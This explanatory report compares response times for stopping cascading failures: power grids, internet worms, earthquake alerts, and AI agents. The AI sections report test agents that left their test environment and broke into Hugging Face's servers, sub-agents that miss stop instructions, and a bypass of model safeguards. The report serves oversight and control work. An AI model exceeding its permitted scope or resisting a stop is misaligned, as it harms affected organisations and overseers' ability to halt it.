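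Other countries automate this switching. France has automated about half of its comparable equipment, according to EPRI. During a seven-second fault in Sweden in 2022, 35 devices switched automatically in quick succession, which helped to prevent a collapse. Seventy-eight seconds would have given such a system plenty of time to act. Automatic switching would at least have pushed the voltage in the right direction in Spain, though nobody has shown that it alone would have prevented the blackout.

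### How quickly must a network block a worm?

Evidence on automatic protection against worms comes mostly from simulation. *Internet Quarantine*, a 2003 paper by Moore, Shannon and colleagues, tested how fast and how widely a defence would have to act. Its simulated worm was modelled on Code Red, the slower predecessor of Slammer. Each infected machine sent ten probes a second to random internet addresses, and 360,000 machines were vulnerable. The paper counted a defence as completely effective if it kept infections to 1 percent of those machines after 24 hours in 95 percent of outbreaks.

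Early in an outbreak, each infected machine infects others at a rate of

β = r × N ÷ 2³²

where r is the number of probes a second, N is the number of vulnerable machines and 2³² is the number of possible addresses. For the simulated worm, this comes to one new infection about every 20 minutes.

One kind of defence blacklists the address of each infected machine. If a machine infects others at a rate β and blacklisting it takes time R, it infects β × R others before it is blocked. The outbreak dies out if that number is below one, so R has to be less than 1/β, or about 20 minutes. The simulations gave the same limit. With a reaction time of two hours or more, the worm infected every vulnerable machine within a day.

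Content filtering works better because it blocks any message containing a pattern typical of the worm, whichever machine sends it. The pattern can come from the first infection, and every later copy matches it. Filtering could take up to two hours and still contain the outbreak. It fails if the worm keeps changing its own code, because then no single pattern fits every copy.

Faster worms leave much less time. At 100 probes a second, blacklisting had to start within three minutes, or filtering within 18, to keep infections to 10 percent. (Moore and colleagues elsewhere give the same 18 minutes for a limit of 1 percent, but their growth equation fits 10 percent better.) At 1,000 probes a second, filtering had to start within two minutes. Slammer, which doubled every 8.5 seconds, would have reached 1 percent of its eventual victims in about 80 seconds if it had started from one machine.

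All these figures assume that every machine on the internet takes part in the defence. Moore and colleagues then limited it to some networks, using a map of real internet connections. With filtering that started after two hours:

- If three-quarters of networks filtered the traffic to and from their own customers, the worm still infected over a quarter of vulnerable machines.
- If only the 40 best-connected internet providers filtered everything that passed through them, it infected less than 5 percent.

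The large providers did better because most traffic between other networks crosses theirs. The 100 best-connected providers covered 99.7 percent of the paths between networks. But against a fast worm, sending 100 probes a second, they could not keep infections below 18 percent even if they reacted in under a second, because the worm spread through the uncovered paths for the rest of the day. Only wider coverage, not a better detector, could have helped at that point.

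The simulations also leave out the hardest part, which is recognising a new worm and producing a reliable pattern within minutes. Moore and colleagues called building such a system "a daunting task". They mention one defence that works without recognising the worm first, in which each computer limits how often it contacts machines it has not contacted before. If every computer did this, a worm could spread up to ten times more slowly, with little trouble for ordinary users. The infection would still grow exponentially, but a filter could arrive up to ten times later and be just as effective.

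### Alerts that outrun an earthquake

Earthquake early warning systems detect a rupture that has already begun, so nobody has to forecast it. The rupture sends out relatively weak waves that travel through the upper crust at about 6 kilometres a second, and stronger ones that travel at about 3.5. Sensors near the source pick up the faster waves, a computer estimates the earthquake's location and size, and an alert goes out over communication links that are far faster than either kind of wave.

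The warning time at a distance d from the source is roughly

d ÷ 3.5 − T

where d is in kilometres and T is the number of seconds from the start of the rupture until the alert arrives. If T is seven seconds, a city 100 kilometres away gets about 21 seconds. Anyone within about 25 kilometres gets nothing, because the strong waves have already passed. Shaking is usually worst inside this zone, so the people in the greatest danger are often the ones the alert can't reach. More sensors and faster computers can shrink the zone. Cutting T to four seconds would reduce its radius to 14 kilometres, but some delay always remains.

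Some machines can respond usefully to a warning of 21 seconds. Japan's high-speed railways cut the power to their trains so that the emergency brakes come on, and BART, a railway around San Francisco, slows its trains automatically. A train travelling at 108 kilometres an hour and slowing by one metre per second each second needs 30 seconds to stop. After 20 seconds it has slowed to 36 kilometres an hour and lost eight-ninths of its energy of motion, so a response can provide most of its benefit even if it doesn't finish before the shaking starts. In October 2004, however, a Japanese high-speed train was close to the source of an earthquake and derailed while still moving fast, though nobody on board died.

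Warning time also depends on how strong the expected shaking must be to trigger an alert. In *The limits of earthquake early warning*, Minson, Meier and colleagues (2018) calculated the most warning that a system with no delays of its own could give, assuming that nobody can tell from the start of a rupture how large it will become. Strong shaking far from the source requires a large earthquake, which takes time to grow. A user who wants alerts only for strong shaking therefore has to wait for the rupture to grow, while the waves are already on their way.

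For example, suppose a rupture 100 kilometres from a city grows large enough within three seconds to cause light shaking there, but takes 20 seconds to grow large enough to cause strong shaking. The first strong waves could arrive after about 29 seconds. Even with no technical delay, an alert for light shaking gives 26 seconds of warning and an alert for strong shaking gives nine. A railway that needs 20 seconds to slow its trains has to use the lower threshold, so it will also brake for many ruptures that stop growing after a few seconds and do no damage.

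Minson and colleagues found that early warning is most useful to users willing to act at fairly low levels of shaking. A railway can tolerate many unnecessary alerts because slowing a train delays it by a few minutes, but a factory that loses a day's production whenever it shuts down may not be able to.

A low threshold also reduces missed alerts. Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* that shaking varies widely from place to place, even when the system has the earthquake's size and location right. Users who ask for alerts only when the forecast reaches a damaging level will more often get no alert for damaging shaking than get a false one. Alerts at much lower levels give better protection overall, but many of them turn out to be unnecessary.

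Earthquake warning systems also make larger mistakes. During Japan's magnitude 9 earthquake in March 2011, the national system underestimated the size of the rupture as it grew, and its public warning did not cover the Tokyo area, where the shaking was strong. In January 2018, the system combined the signals of two small, widely separated earthquakes and warned of strong shaking that did not occur.

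### What happens when the failure is unfamiliar?

Automatic protection is most likely to work when engineers understand how the failure happens, a device can measure it quickly near where it starts or where it would do harm, and people can tolerate an unnecessary response. It also has to cover enough of the system.

| Protection | Measurement | Action | Cost if unnecessary | Coverage needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
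| Frequency relays | Frequency at a substation | Disconnect a block of customers | Some people lose power | Enough demand to cover the shortfall |
| Automatic reactors | Voltage at a substation | Absorb reactive power | Usually small | Every region, because voltage is local |
| Worm filter | A pattern in each message | Discard the message | Some legitimate traffic may fail | Nearly every path |
| Earthquake alert | Shaking near the source | Slow trains | A few minutes' delay | Sensors close to every dangerous fault |

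The Iberian relays were designed for a shortage of generation, but this cascade started with high voltage. The relays could detect falling frequency in any substation, both countries had accepted that some customers might lose power, and the scheme covered the whole peninsula. This wide coverage did harm, because relays all over Spain and Portugal disconnected customers, which raised the voltage further. The power plants' own protection did similar harm. Disconnecting at high voltage may protect one plant's equipment, but when many plants do it at once, the grid loses both their power and their help in holding the voltage down.

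EPRI reports, however, that Spain already had persistent trouble with high voltage, including frequent disconnections of plants and customers. Bialek writes that the rise on 28 April "was NOT unexpected". But according to ECO News, the panel's representatives told journalists that voltage control had not been mandatory for these plants because high voltage had never caused such an incident. Engineers knew the weakness and had equipment to deal with it, but they had not prepared for a cascade that ran from the first large disconnection to the point of no return in 21 seconds.

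The European scale for classifying incidents also missed the high voltage in Spain. *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), a blog that reposts part of the panel's report, shows that voltage was more than 10 percent above normal for 16 seconds, but the scale counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds. Spain therefore had no voltage violations on that scale. The earlier oscillations did not count as a violation either.

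The panel recommends automatic reactors, renewable plants that respond to voltage, and defence plans that detect fast voltage changes. These measures should help against similar cascades, which may not be rare. ENTSO-E has since blamed high voltage for a blackout in North Macedonia too, according to Balkan Green Energy News.

Some protection depends less on knowing the failure in advance, because it acts directly on the quantity that has to stay within bounds. A limit on new connections slows any worm that spreads by contacting many unfamiliar machines, including a worm nobody has seen before. An automatic reactor lowers high voltage whether an oscillation, a faulty transformer or a sudden drop in solar output caused it. Engineers still have to choose the right quantity, since a worm that spread slowly through machines already in regular contact would stay under the connection limit.

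Cutting off the affected part of the grid is another option when nobody understands the cause. EPRI mentions a scheme that would shut down the region where voltage is high to save the rest of the grid, but calls it very risky and hard to design. The scheme would have to draw the boundary correctly within seconds, and opening lines would shift power onto others, which might then fail too.

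## How quickly could AI agents be stopped?

Whoever controls the computer an AI agent runs on can end its program in under a second, but noticing the problem and deciding to act take much longer. OpenAI needed about five and a half hours to begin stopping its agents after the alert of 19 July 2026, and now aims for about an hour in severe cases. Few other first-hand figures seem to exist. OpenAI also had the advantage of running the agents on its own machines, whereas a business attacked by somebody else's agents has to stop them in other ways.

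An agent's language model plans each step, and software called a harness carries it out. People can stop the agent by cutting off the model, halting the harness, or closing the accounts and network connections the agent uses.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that who can stop AI agents depends on how the agents are governed. If one organisation governs all the agents, it can stop all of them. If several organisations let their agents work together under agreed rules, no single organisation can stop the whole group. On the open internet, no central authority can stop everything.

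### Limits that are always on

A rate limit restricts how many actions an agent can take in a given time, and a population cap restricts how many agents can run at once. Neither has any response latency, because both are in force before anything goes wrong. They don't stop a faulty agent, but they limit what it can do while people are still working out what is happening:

most actions before the stop = agents × actions per minute each × minutes until the stop

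If a company allows 100 agents, limits each to three actions a minute and needs 40 minutes to stop them, the agents can take at most 12,000 actions in that time. Halving any of the three numbers halves the total. A company that can't respond faster can get the same protection by lowering the limit on agents or on actions per minute, though this will also slow the agents' ordinary work.

Counting actions is a crude measure, since a single command can delete a database. For agents that handle money, limiting how much they can spend in an hour would be more useful than limiting the number of payments.

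A tiered circuit breaker adds stronger responses as activity rises. For example, a breaker might watch a group of agents that normally takes 100 actions a minute. It counts their actions in the past 60 seconds, alerts staff if the count passes 200 and pauses the agents if it passes 500. If a fault pushes the agents to 1,000 actions a minute, the alert goes out after about seven seconds and the pause begins after about 27. By then the agents have taken roughly 440 actions since the fault began. Staff have only 20 seconds between the alert and the pause, so the breaker has to pause the agents automatically. A fault that raises activity to only 190 actions a minute triggers neither the alert nor the pause.

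The operator needs somewhere to count the actions. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose markets in which agents trade with each other in a controlled environment separated from the open internet. The agents would reach outside data only through approved gateways. A gateway would be a good place for a rate limit or circuit breaker, because its operator could count requests without relying on the agents to report them. The count would miss any action that did not pass through the gateway.

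Tomašev and colleagues designed their framework for a future network of agents much larger than today's, so its safeguards have no track record at that scale. Stock exchanges have used automatic halts for years, but their experience may not apply to agents that can try a different tool when a request fails.

### Stopping agents that have started other agents

A lead agent may divide a task among sub-agents, which may start sub-agents of their own. The operator could tell the lead agent to stop and have each agent pass the instruction to the sub-agents it started.

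An instruction to stop takes longer to reach every agent when it has to pass through more levels. If a lead agent starts ten sub-agents, each of those starts ten more, and each of those starts another ten, there are 1,111 agents on four levels. An agent that is busy with a step may not read the instruction until it finishes that step. If a step takes up to 30 seconds, each level can add up to 30 seconds, so the last agents may not stop for two minutes.

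Some agents may never stop. If each handover fails 1 percent of the time, about 32 of the 1,110 sub-agents will miss the instruction to stop, on average. Almost all of these will be at the bottom level, which the instruction reaches only after three handovers. If one agent at the top level froze, the 110 agents below it would keep running.

An operator can stop all its agents within seconds, however many levels of sub-agents there are, by keeping a list of every agent and ending their programs directly. The operator has to block new agents first, or some may start while the others are shutting down. But a direct stop works only on machines the operator controls. If a sub-agent has passed work to an agent at another company, the operator can only ask that company to stop it.

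Many of the July attackers suddenly went silent on 12 July, which is weak evidence that a large group of agents can stop almost at once. This was not a planned shutdown test, and many other agents stayed active.

### Permission that runs out

The operator can also give agents permission that expires unless somebody renews it, which stops an agent even if a stop instruction never reaches it. If permission lasts an hour and staff refuse the next renewal, the agent can continue for up to an hour after the trouble starts, or 30 minutes on average if the trouble starts at a random point in the hour.

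When software renews an agent's permission automatically, somebody still has to notice a problem and block the renewal. If a person has to approve each renewal, a forgotten agent will stop when its permission expires, even if nobody has detected a fault. But if 1,000 agents need renewal every day, spending one minute on each would take a reviewer nearly 17 hours a day.

Permissions that expire sooner reduce the delay but make the renewal service more important. If 1,000 agents need new permission every five minutes, the service has to handle 200 renewals a minute. If it breaks down, all the agents will lose their permission within five minutes, including any doing essential work.

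### Withdrawing credentials and network access

An organisation under attack can cancel the passwords and keys an agent is using, or block its connection, without knowing whose agent it is. Hugging Face shut out the July attackers a week before anyone traced them to OpenAI.

How quickly an AI agent can be stopped depends mainly on how long it takes to find every credential it holds. Cancelling one may take seconds, but an agent that has been inside a network for two days may have copied many others. Some services also check only whether a credential has expired, not whether its issuer has cancelled it. A cancelled credential keeps working on those services until it expires, so R includes the time left until then.

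Blocking a network connection can be faster because one change may cut off many agents. It can also cut off legitimate users on the same connection.

Either way, the agent itself keeps running. OpenAI's hacking test was still active on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had locked out the test's agents. Programs that an agent has installed on a server can also keep running, so the server's owner has to find and remove them separately.

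### Suspending a whole model

The company that provides a language model can stop it from answering anyone. Every agent that depends on the model then halts when it next needs a reply, usually within seconds or minutes.

In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from all users, although not because of a runaway agent. Perez (2026) recounts in *The Law of Stop* that the US government ordered the company on 12 June to bar foreign nationals from both models, citing a demonstrated way of bypassing their safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

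According to an Axios headline that Perez cites, Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable down. That was a deadline, so the withdrawal may have been faster. The government had already decided what Anthropic had to do, so the 90 minutes didn't include most of what usually makes a response slow. A company responding to its own alert would first have to interpret the evidence and agree on a decision.

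The episode also shows how a narrow order can lead to a broad shutdown when the company cannot carry it out narrowly. All Mythos users lost access, including organisations that were defending computer systems. Fable had been public for only three days, so probably few businesses relied on it. Suspending an established model could do much more damage.

Restarting took far longer than stopping. Anthropic trained new software to block the bypass and restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

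The table below gives rough estimates of latency. For the last three rows, the time runs from the decision to act.

| Means | Who can act | What it depends on measuring | Latency | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit or population cap | Operator of the harness or gateway | Number or value of actions, or number of agents | None | Everything within the limit |
| Tiered circuit breaker | Operator of the harness or gateway | A rise in activity | Seconds | Harm that causes no unusual rise |
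| Expiring permission | Issuer of the permission | Time since the last renewal | Up to the full life of the permission | Anything that needs no permission |
| Shutdown passed to sub-agents | Operator of the lead agent | Which agents are running | Seconds to minutes | Agents that miss the message |
| Withdrawing access | Agent's operator or the owner of the system it uses | Which credentials and connections the agent uses | Seconds for one credential, perhaps days for all of them | The agent, on other systems |
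| Suspending a model | Provider | Which services use the model | Minutes to an hour or two | Programs already running, and agents using other models |

### How much testing have these stops had?

The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos is the only case here in which a provider suspended a whole model for all its users. Hugging Face's lockout was a real but narrower stop, and it came at the end of an attack that had lasted for days. Neither was a timed rehearsal, and neither shows how fast an ordinary business could cut off an agent it had connected to dozens of services.

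Perez checked about 1,400 recorded incidents of harm from AI to see whether anyone had stopped the system. He had two language models classify the incidents separately, using rules he had fixed in advance. Nobody stopped the system in roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 incidents he kept. Stops are probably more common than this figure suggests, since people are less likely to record an incident if somebody stops it before it does much harm.

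According to the analysis, cases where a stop had been possible but nobody made one mostly lacked legal authority or an institution able to act when the harm was economic, social or informational. Those involving physical harms or AI agents mostly lacked the technical ability to stop the system. If that is right, giving officials the power to order a shutdown will not help much with agents unless somebody also builds the means to carry it out.

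People can hesitate to stop a machine even when doing so requires no permission or expert knowledge. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at a station near Boston, where an escalator caught a man's clothing. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, which would have worked almost instantly. An employee eventually stopped the escalator, but the man died ten days later.

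A drill that starts when somebody presses the button would miss that kind of delay. A better drill would start with a realistic alert to whoever is on duty and end when the last agent has stopped.

### What a stop leaves behind

Stopping an agent prevents further actions but does not reverse earlier ones. A bank may not be able to recover a payment that has gone through, and a company cannot restore a deleted file without a backup. Marlin, a security commentator quoted by Computer Weekly, says that by the time somebody shuts down an attacking agent, it may already have found weaknesses in a network and established a way back in.

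A payment reaches its point of no return when it becomes final. An agent that makes one bad payment a minute therefore creates a new point of no return every minute. Stopping the agent after 40 minutes is too late for the first 40 payments but prevents the rest.

Companies can move those points later. If payments wait an hour before leaving the company's account, the same response can cancel all 40. If deleted files go into a recoverable store for 30 days, staff have a month to notice the mistake. A delay does very little harm to routine payments, but it would be unacceptable for an agent that trades shares or controls the voltage in a power grid.

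Tomašev and colleagues propose a stricter version, in which a person checks agents' outputs, such as code and financial transactions, before they affect the real world. This prevents a harmful action if the checker recognises it. But an agent that acts every 20 seconds takes 180 actions an hour. If each check takes a minute, one agent would keep three people busy. If only one action in 60 needs checking, because the rest are easy to reverse, one person could cover 20 agents.

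Stopping an agent at the wrong moment can also cause harm. An agent that is moving customer records to a new database may have deleted some old records before writing the new ones. Ending its program then could lose data that would have been safe if it had run for another second. Perez compares such cases to a process plant, where operators have to shut equipment down in a set order. To stop safely, an agent may have to finish or reverse its current step, which adds to R.

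### What the proposed laws would require

The AI Kill Switch Act would require American developers of the most powerful systems to be able to stop them. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the US House of Representatives in July 2026 (Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). Two weeks later, Lieu said on television that Congress needed to pass it that year (Congressman Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Congress had not enacted any law of this kind by early October, when Perez completed his article.

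The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. Companies that offer such a system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off all users or particular accounts, and shut the system down completely.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use these powers after deciding that a serious incident had occurred. These incidents include unintended behaviour that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. They also include earlier signs of trouble, such as a system interfering with a shutdown or pursuing a goal nobody intended. As Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains, the company would carry out the order, and the government would not have a switch of its own.

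The bill sets time limits for almost everything except the stop:

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Company reports an incident to the Secretary | 15 days after becoming aware of it |
| Secretary consults two other officials and issues an order | No limit |
| Company stops or restricts the system | No limit |
| Company saves its records, notifies users and confirms that it has obeyed | "As soon as practicable" |
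| Company asks the Secretary to reconsider | 48 hours after the order, which stays in force meanwhile |
| Secretary answers that request | Five days |

Fines for disobeying an order could reach $20 million a day, which gives a company a strong reason to act but little guidance on whether an hour is fast enough. The bill also excuses a technical defect if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. A company could therefore find that its shutdown didn't work, fix it 30 days later, and still comply.

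It is unclear whether the bill would have covered the Hugging Face attack, which helped prompt it. The bill's definition of an incident excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". The agents were taking a test, but they had left the test environment and were breaking into a real company's servers, so lawyers could argue either side.

California has moved towards a similar power. On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies to recommend ways to require a kill switch, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The order did not require companies to have one. In 2024, Newsom vetoed a bill that would have done so.

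The agencies' report followed in November. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), companies would need independently verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that developers would have to show they can shut their models down. They would also have to report critical incidents within 48 hours, instead of the current 15 days.

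Under recommendations for California described in UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, a shutdown order would take effect immediately, while a court reviewed it. Carrying out the order would still take time. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control, and would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat. The recommendations are not binding, and California has no such power until its legislature grants it.

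On 19 November, members of Congress outlined another proposal, the SAFE AI Act, which would give the government emergency authority over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Four days later, Bureau of AI's blog post *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* noted that neither this outline nor California's proposal had become law, and criticised both for relying on judgments of danger instead of measurements.

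The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings them to a safe state. This requirement will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that many agents may not count as high-risk. They also warn that dividing enforcement between national authorities and the EU's AI Office could delay intervention.

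Perez examined 40 laws and other instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements to stop AI systems in only seven. None of the seven fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system could restart. The 90-minute deadline in June came from an export-control order, not a law about stopping AI.

### Would an official order come in time?

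In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, said the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law immediately against a computer intrusion.

The dates of the July attack support him. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had ended it. A report 15 days later would have reached the government on 4 August. Even California's proposed 48-hour deadline would have allowed OpenAI to wait until 22 July. Officials might have learned of the attack sooner from Hugging Face, but they would not yet have known which company to order to stop.

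A shutdown order could still help when an incident continues for weeks or a company refuses to act. CalMatters describes dealing with such refusals as the purpose of California's proposed power. A law could also prepare companies to stop agents faster before any order is issued, by requiring them to build a shutdown mechanism and prove that it works. The demonstrations proposed in California might expose gaps like Knight Capital's lack of a procedure for disconnecting a faulty system from the market. The federal bill would require companies to be able to shut down their systems but not to test that ability regularly, though officials could inspect a company after an order.

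Thierer also worries that companies would do the minimum the law requires instead of competing to be safer. That is a reasonable concern about a rule that requires only that a switch exist. It would be less of a problem if companies had to publish how long their shutdowns took, because customers could then compare the times.

Marlin also argues in Computer Weekly that detection is the real bottleneck, because nobody can shut down something they haven't seen. The July attack supports this. Marlin further objects that nobody has defined who would decide on a shutdown, or how fast. The bill does name the official who would decide, so only the objection about speed holds. Finally, Marlin warns that a shutdown mechanism at every large AI company would be an attractive target for criminals, who might fake an order or demand a ransom. Companies could require several people to confirm an order, but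 each confirmation would add to R.

A false alarm could also be expensive. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that the bill raises concerns about whether businesses could keep operating if officials shut down a model they used. A hospital or payment company might unknowingly depend on a model that one of its suppliers uses.

The bill partly addresses this concern. Officials writing the rules would have to consider gentler measures, including slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities, or moving services to a backup or an earlier version. They would also have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure. But a company can use a gentler measure quickly only if it has prepared it in advance. In June, Anthropic had no way to exclude only foreign nationals, so it had to cut off all users or none. A company with no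 backup version ready would face the same choice.

Even a well-prepared company can stop only the systems it controls. If a model is freely downloadable, anyone with a copy can keep running it after the developer shuts down its own service, and an American shutdown order would not apply to copies abroad.

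## Which responses should be automatic, and which left to people?

A machine can usually respond sooner than a person, but it will act on warnings that a person might have recognised as false. Whether to automate a response therefore depends on how much harm responding to a false alarm would do, as well as on how fast the cascade spreads.

### When is a warning worth acting on?

On average, it pays to act on a warning if

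p × e × H > c

Here p is the chance that the warning is right, H is the harm the failure would do, e is the expected share of that harm that the response would prevent, and c is the cost of acting. If the response comes too late, e falls to zero.

Suppose a warning is right 2 percent of the time, the failure would cost $1 million, and acting costs $5,000. An automatic response that prevents all the harm (e = 1) saves an average of 0.02 × 1 × $1,000,000 = $20,000 per warning, so it is worth taking. A committee that meets the next morning might prevent only a tenth of the harm (e = 0.1), which would save $2,000 per warning, less than the cost of acting.

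The automatic response is worthwhile even though 49 of every 50 warnings are false, because it breaks even when only one warning in 200 is right. The committee needs one in 20 to be right to break even. If the detector becomes so sensitive that only one warning in 250 is right, the automatic response saves 4 per warning, which is less than it costs.

The result also changes if acting costs 30, because the automatic response then loses 10 per warning on average. The committee has an advantage here because it can examine each warning and reject the false ones. The table shows the net gain or loss over 100 warnings, two of which are right, assuming the committee always identifies those two. In the last column, a machine responds to every warning with a pause that costs 5 and holds off all the harm until the committee has decided.

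| Cost of the action | Machine acts on every warning | Committee acts on the two real ones | Machine pauses, then committee decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +1,500 | +190 | +1,490 |
| 30 | −1,000 | +140 | +1,440 |
| 200 | −18,000 | −200 | +1,100 |

In practice, committees make mistakes and pauses rarely hold off all the harm. Still, the table shows why a pause that causes little disruption is so useful when the full response would cause a lot.

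The cost of a stop also depends on how soon somebody can reverse it. If stopping a service costs 0.5 a minute and staff need ten minutes to check the warning and restart, c is 5. If the stop comes at night and nobody arrives for eight hours, c is 240. Since the automatic stop saves 20 per warning, it is worthwhile only if somebody can restart the service within 40 minutes. An irreversible action, such as wiping a server that has no backup, does its full damage at every false alarm, so a machine should take it only when the warning is much more reliable.

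*Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a paper from the non-profit coalition Partnership on AI, recommends matching the strength of monitoring to the stakes, how easily people can reverse the agent's actions, and what the agent's tools and memory allow it to do. It also warns that badly calibrated monitoring can overwhelm operators or miss critical failures.

The formula uses averages, so a company that could not survive the loss should be willing to pay more for protection than the formula gives. Also, e can be negative, as it was when relays cut off customers during the Iberian blackout of 2025.

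### Thirty minutes in a nuclear control room

Estimating e for every fault would be difficult, and nuclear regulators partly avoid the problem by using a fixed period. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, covers faults that typically need a response in less than 30 minutes. For these faults, "safety systems should be initiated automatically and no human intervention should then be necessary". In effect, designers must assume that operators prevent nothing in the first half hour.

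Other bodies use similar periods. The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association wants reactors designed so that "operator action to initiate safety systems is not necessary within 30 minutes". Designers who depart from this must justify it, and operators must practise the action regularly on a full simulator. Guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency gives example periods of 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere on the site.

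The half-hour rule requires designers to provide enough automatic protection to carry the plant through the period just after an event begins. ONR explains that people are most likely to make mistakes then, when they are under stress and facing many alarms without yet understanding the situation. The half hour was not derived from measurements of how long operators take.

For example, suppose a safety system has to start within 35 minutes of an alarm. Operators would need 12 minutes to understand the fault and 10 to start the system, so they would probably finish after 22. But the designer must assume that they begin starting the system at 30 minutes and finish at 40, which is too late, so the system has to start automatically. If the operators needed 45 minutes to understand the fault, the designer would have to use 45 instead of 30.

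The rule limits what a designer can rely on, but operators can still start a safety system early or step in if it fails. They should not be able to switch off a system that is working correctly while the signal that started it continues, because an unnecessary shutdown is usually much less harmful than cancelling a necessary one.

ONR allows exceptions for simple tasks. A crane driver may get credit for reacting in less than half an hour, because the driver is already controlling the load, the possible faults are few and obvious, and the right response is always to stop. Someone watching a single AI agent might be in a similar position if stopping it were always safe, but an engineer woken at night by an alert about hundreds of agents would not be.

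A fixed period will be too long for some tasks and too short for others. ONR uses it to check whether a plant can withstand the faults it was designed for. When estimating a plant's overall risk, ONR wants the most realistic timings available, which is closer to the NRC's method of comparing the time required with the time available.

### Alarms in chemical plants

Engineers in the process industries, such as chemicals and oil refining, compare the operator's response time with the time available for each hazard. In *Process safety time*, EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, defines the available time as the time between a failure in the process or its controls and the hazardous event that would follow without protection.

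Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, start the clock at the alarm instead, which makes their figure close to L. They first estimate it as

time available = (dangerous level − alarm level) ÷ rate of change

and then check the result with a simulation of the plant.

They applied the method to equipment for separating xylene, a chemical used in making plastics. In the main column, the pressure alarm goes off at 0.9 bar and the vessel's limit is 5.3 bar. If the pressure rose by 0.4 bar a minute, a rate invented for this example, an operator would have 11 minutes. Lowering the alarm to 0.7 bar would add only half a minute and would cause more false alarms, because the normal pressure is 0.6 bar.

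Akintoye and Harrow cite the 2007 edition of an EEMUA guide, which recommends that operators have at least about 20 to 30 minutes to respond. They simulated a rise in pressure, a loss of liquid and an overheating compressor. All three left operators far less time than that, so Akintoye and Harrow concluded that an alarm could not count as effective protection against any of them. EEMUA (2024) published a fourth edition, so the recommended minimum may have changed.

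Automatic protection must also meet a time limit. Dearden (2022) reports in *Specifying SIF Response Time* a common rule of thumb that an automatic safety function should respond in less than half the process safety time. If the process safety time were 11 minutes, the function should respond in less than five and a half minutes.

Even with enough time, people sometimes fail to act. According to Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the typical assumption is that an operator in a well-designed system fails on one alarm in ten. Exceptional care with alarms, instructions and training might reduce this to one in a hundred at best. The operator's e is therefore at most 0.9 in ordinary conditions, even if the harm is still fully preventable when the alarm sounds.

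HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions in the Chemical, Oil & Gas* notes that the relevant engineering standard does allow an operator to be part of a safety system. But a company that relies on an alarm to prevent a major accident has to do more documentation, training and testing than for an ordinary alarm.

Automatic devices fail too. At the Buncefield oil depot in England, a faulty sensor kept a tank's high-level alarm from sounding. The independent switch that should have cut off the flow also failed, and the tank overflowed and exploded. A company that automates a response still has to test it, and e should include the device's failure rate, just as it includes the operator's.

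### Should central banks lend automatically?

Central banks have traditionally preferred to wait until a crisis to decide whether to provide emergency loans. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) argues that this may be too slow once AI systems make many of the decisions in financial markets.

When a shock hits, each firm has to decide whether to stay in the market or run by selling risky assets and withdrawing its money. The first to sell get the best prices. AI systems may assess the shock more accurately than people and respond faster, and many of them use similar data and methods. If they classify a shock as harmless, they may buy what others are selling and calm the market. If they predict a crisis, each will try to get out before the others. A crisis that once took days or weeks could then take minutes or hours, according to *How central banks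 can meet the financial stability challenges arising from artificial intelligence* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2025).

Their model describes the effect of speed on investors' decisions. The financial system has a certain resilience, which is the share of investors who can leave before it fails. A run occurs if resilience is below

k × [(1 − m) × s + m]

Here k is the cost of staying invested divided by the return if no crisis occurs, before subtracting that cost. The variable m is the share of investors that are AI systems, and s is the chance that a human who tries to leave gets out in time. AI systems always get out in time.

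Suppose k is 0.4 and s is 0.5. If all investors are human, a run occurs when resilience is below 0.2. If half are AI systems, the limit rises to 0.3. A market with a resilience of 0.25 would be safe with only human investors, but not if half were AI systems. Faster investors drain money from the system, unlike people who try to leave and fail, and that gives everyone else more reason to run.

This supports the claim that fast investors can make runs more likely. But the model doesn't measure time in real units, so it can't confirm the prediction that runs will take minutes or hours, which is a judgment about technology and markets. Runs can already be very fast without AI making the decisions, as at Silicon Valley Bank.

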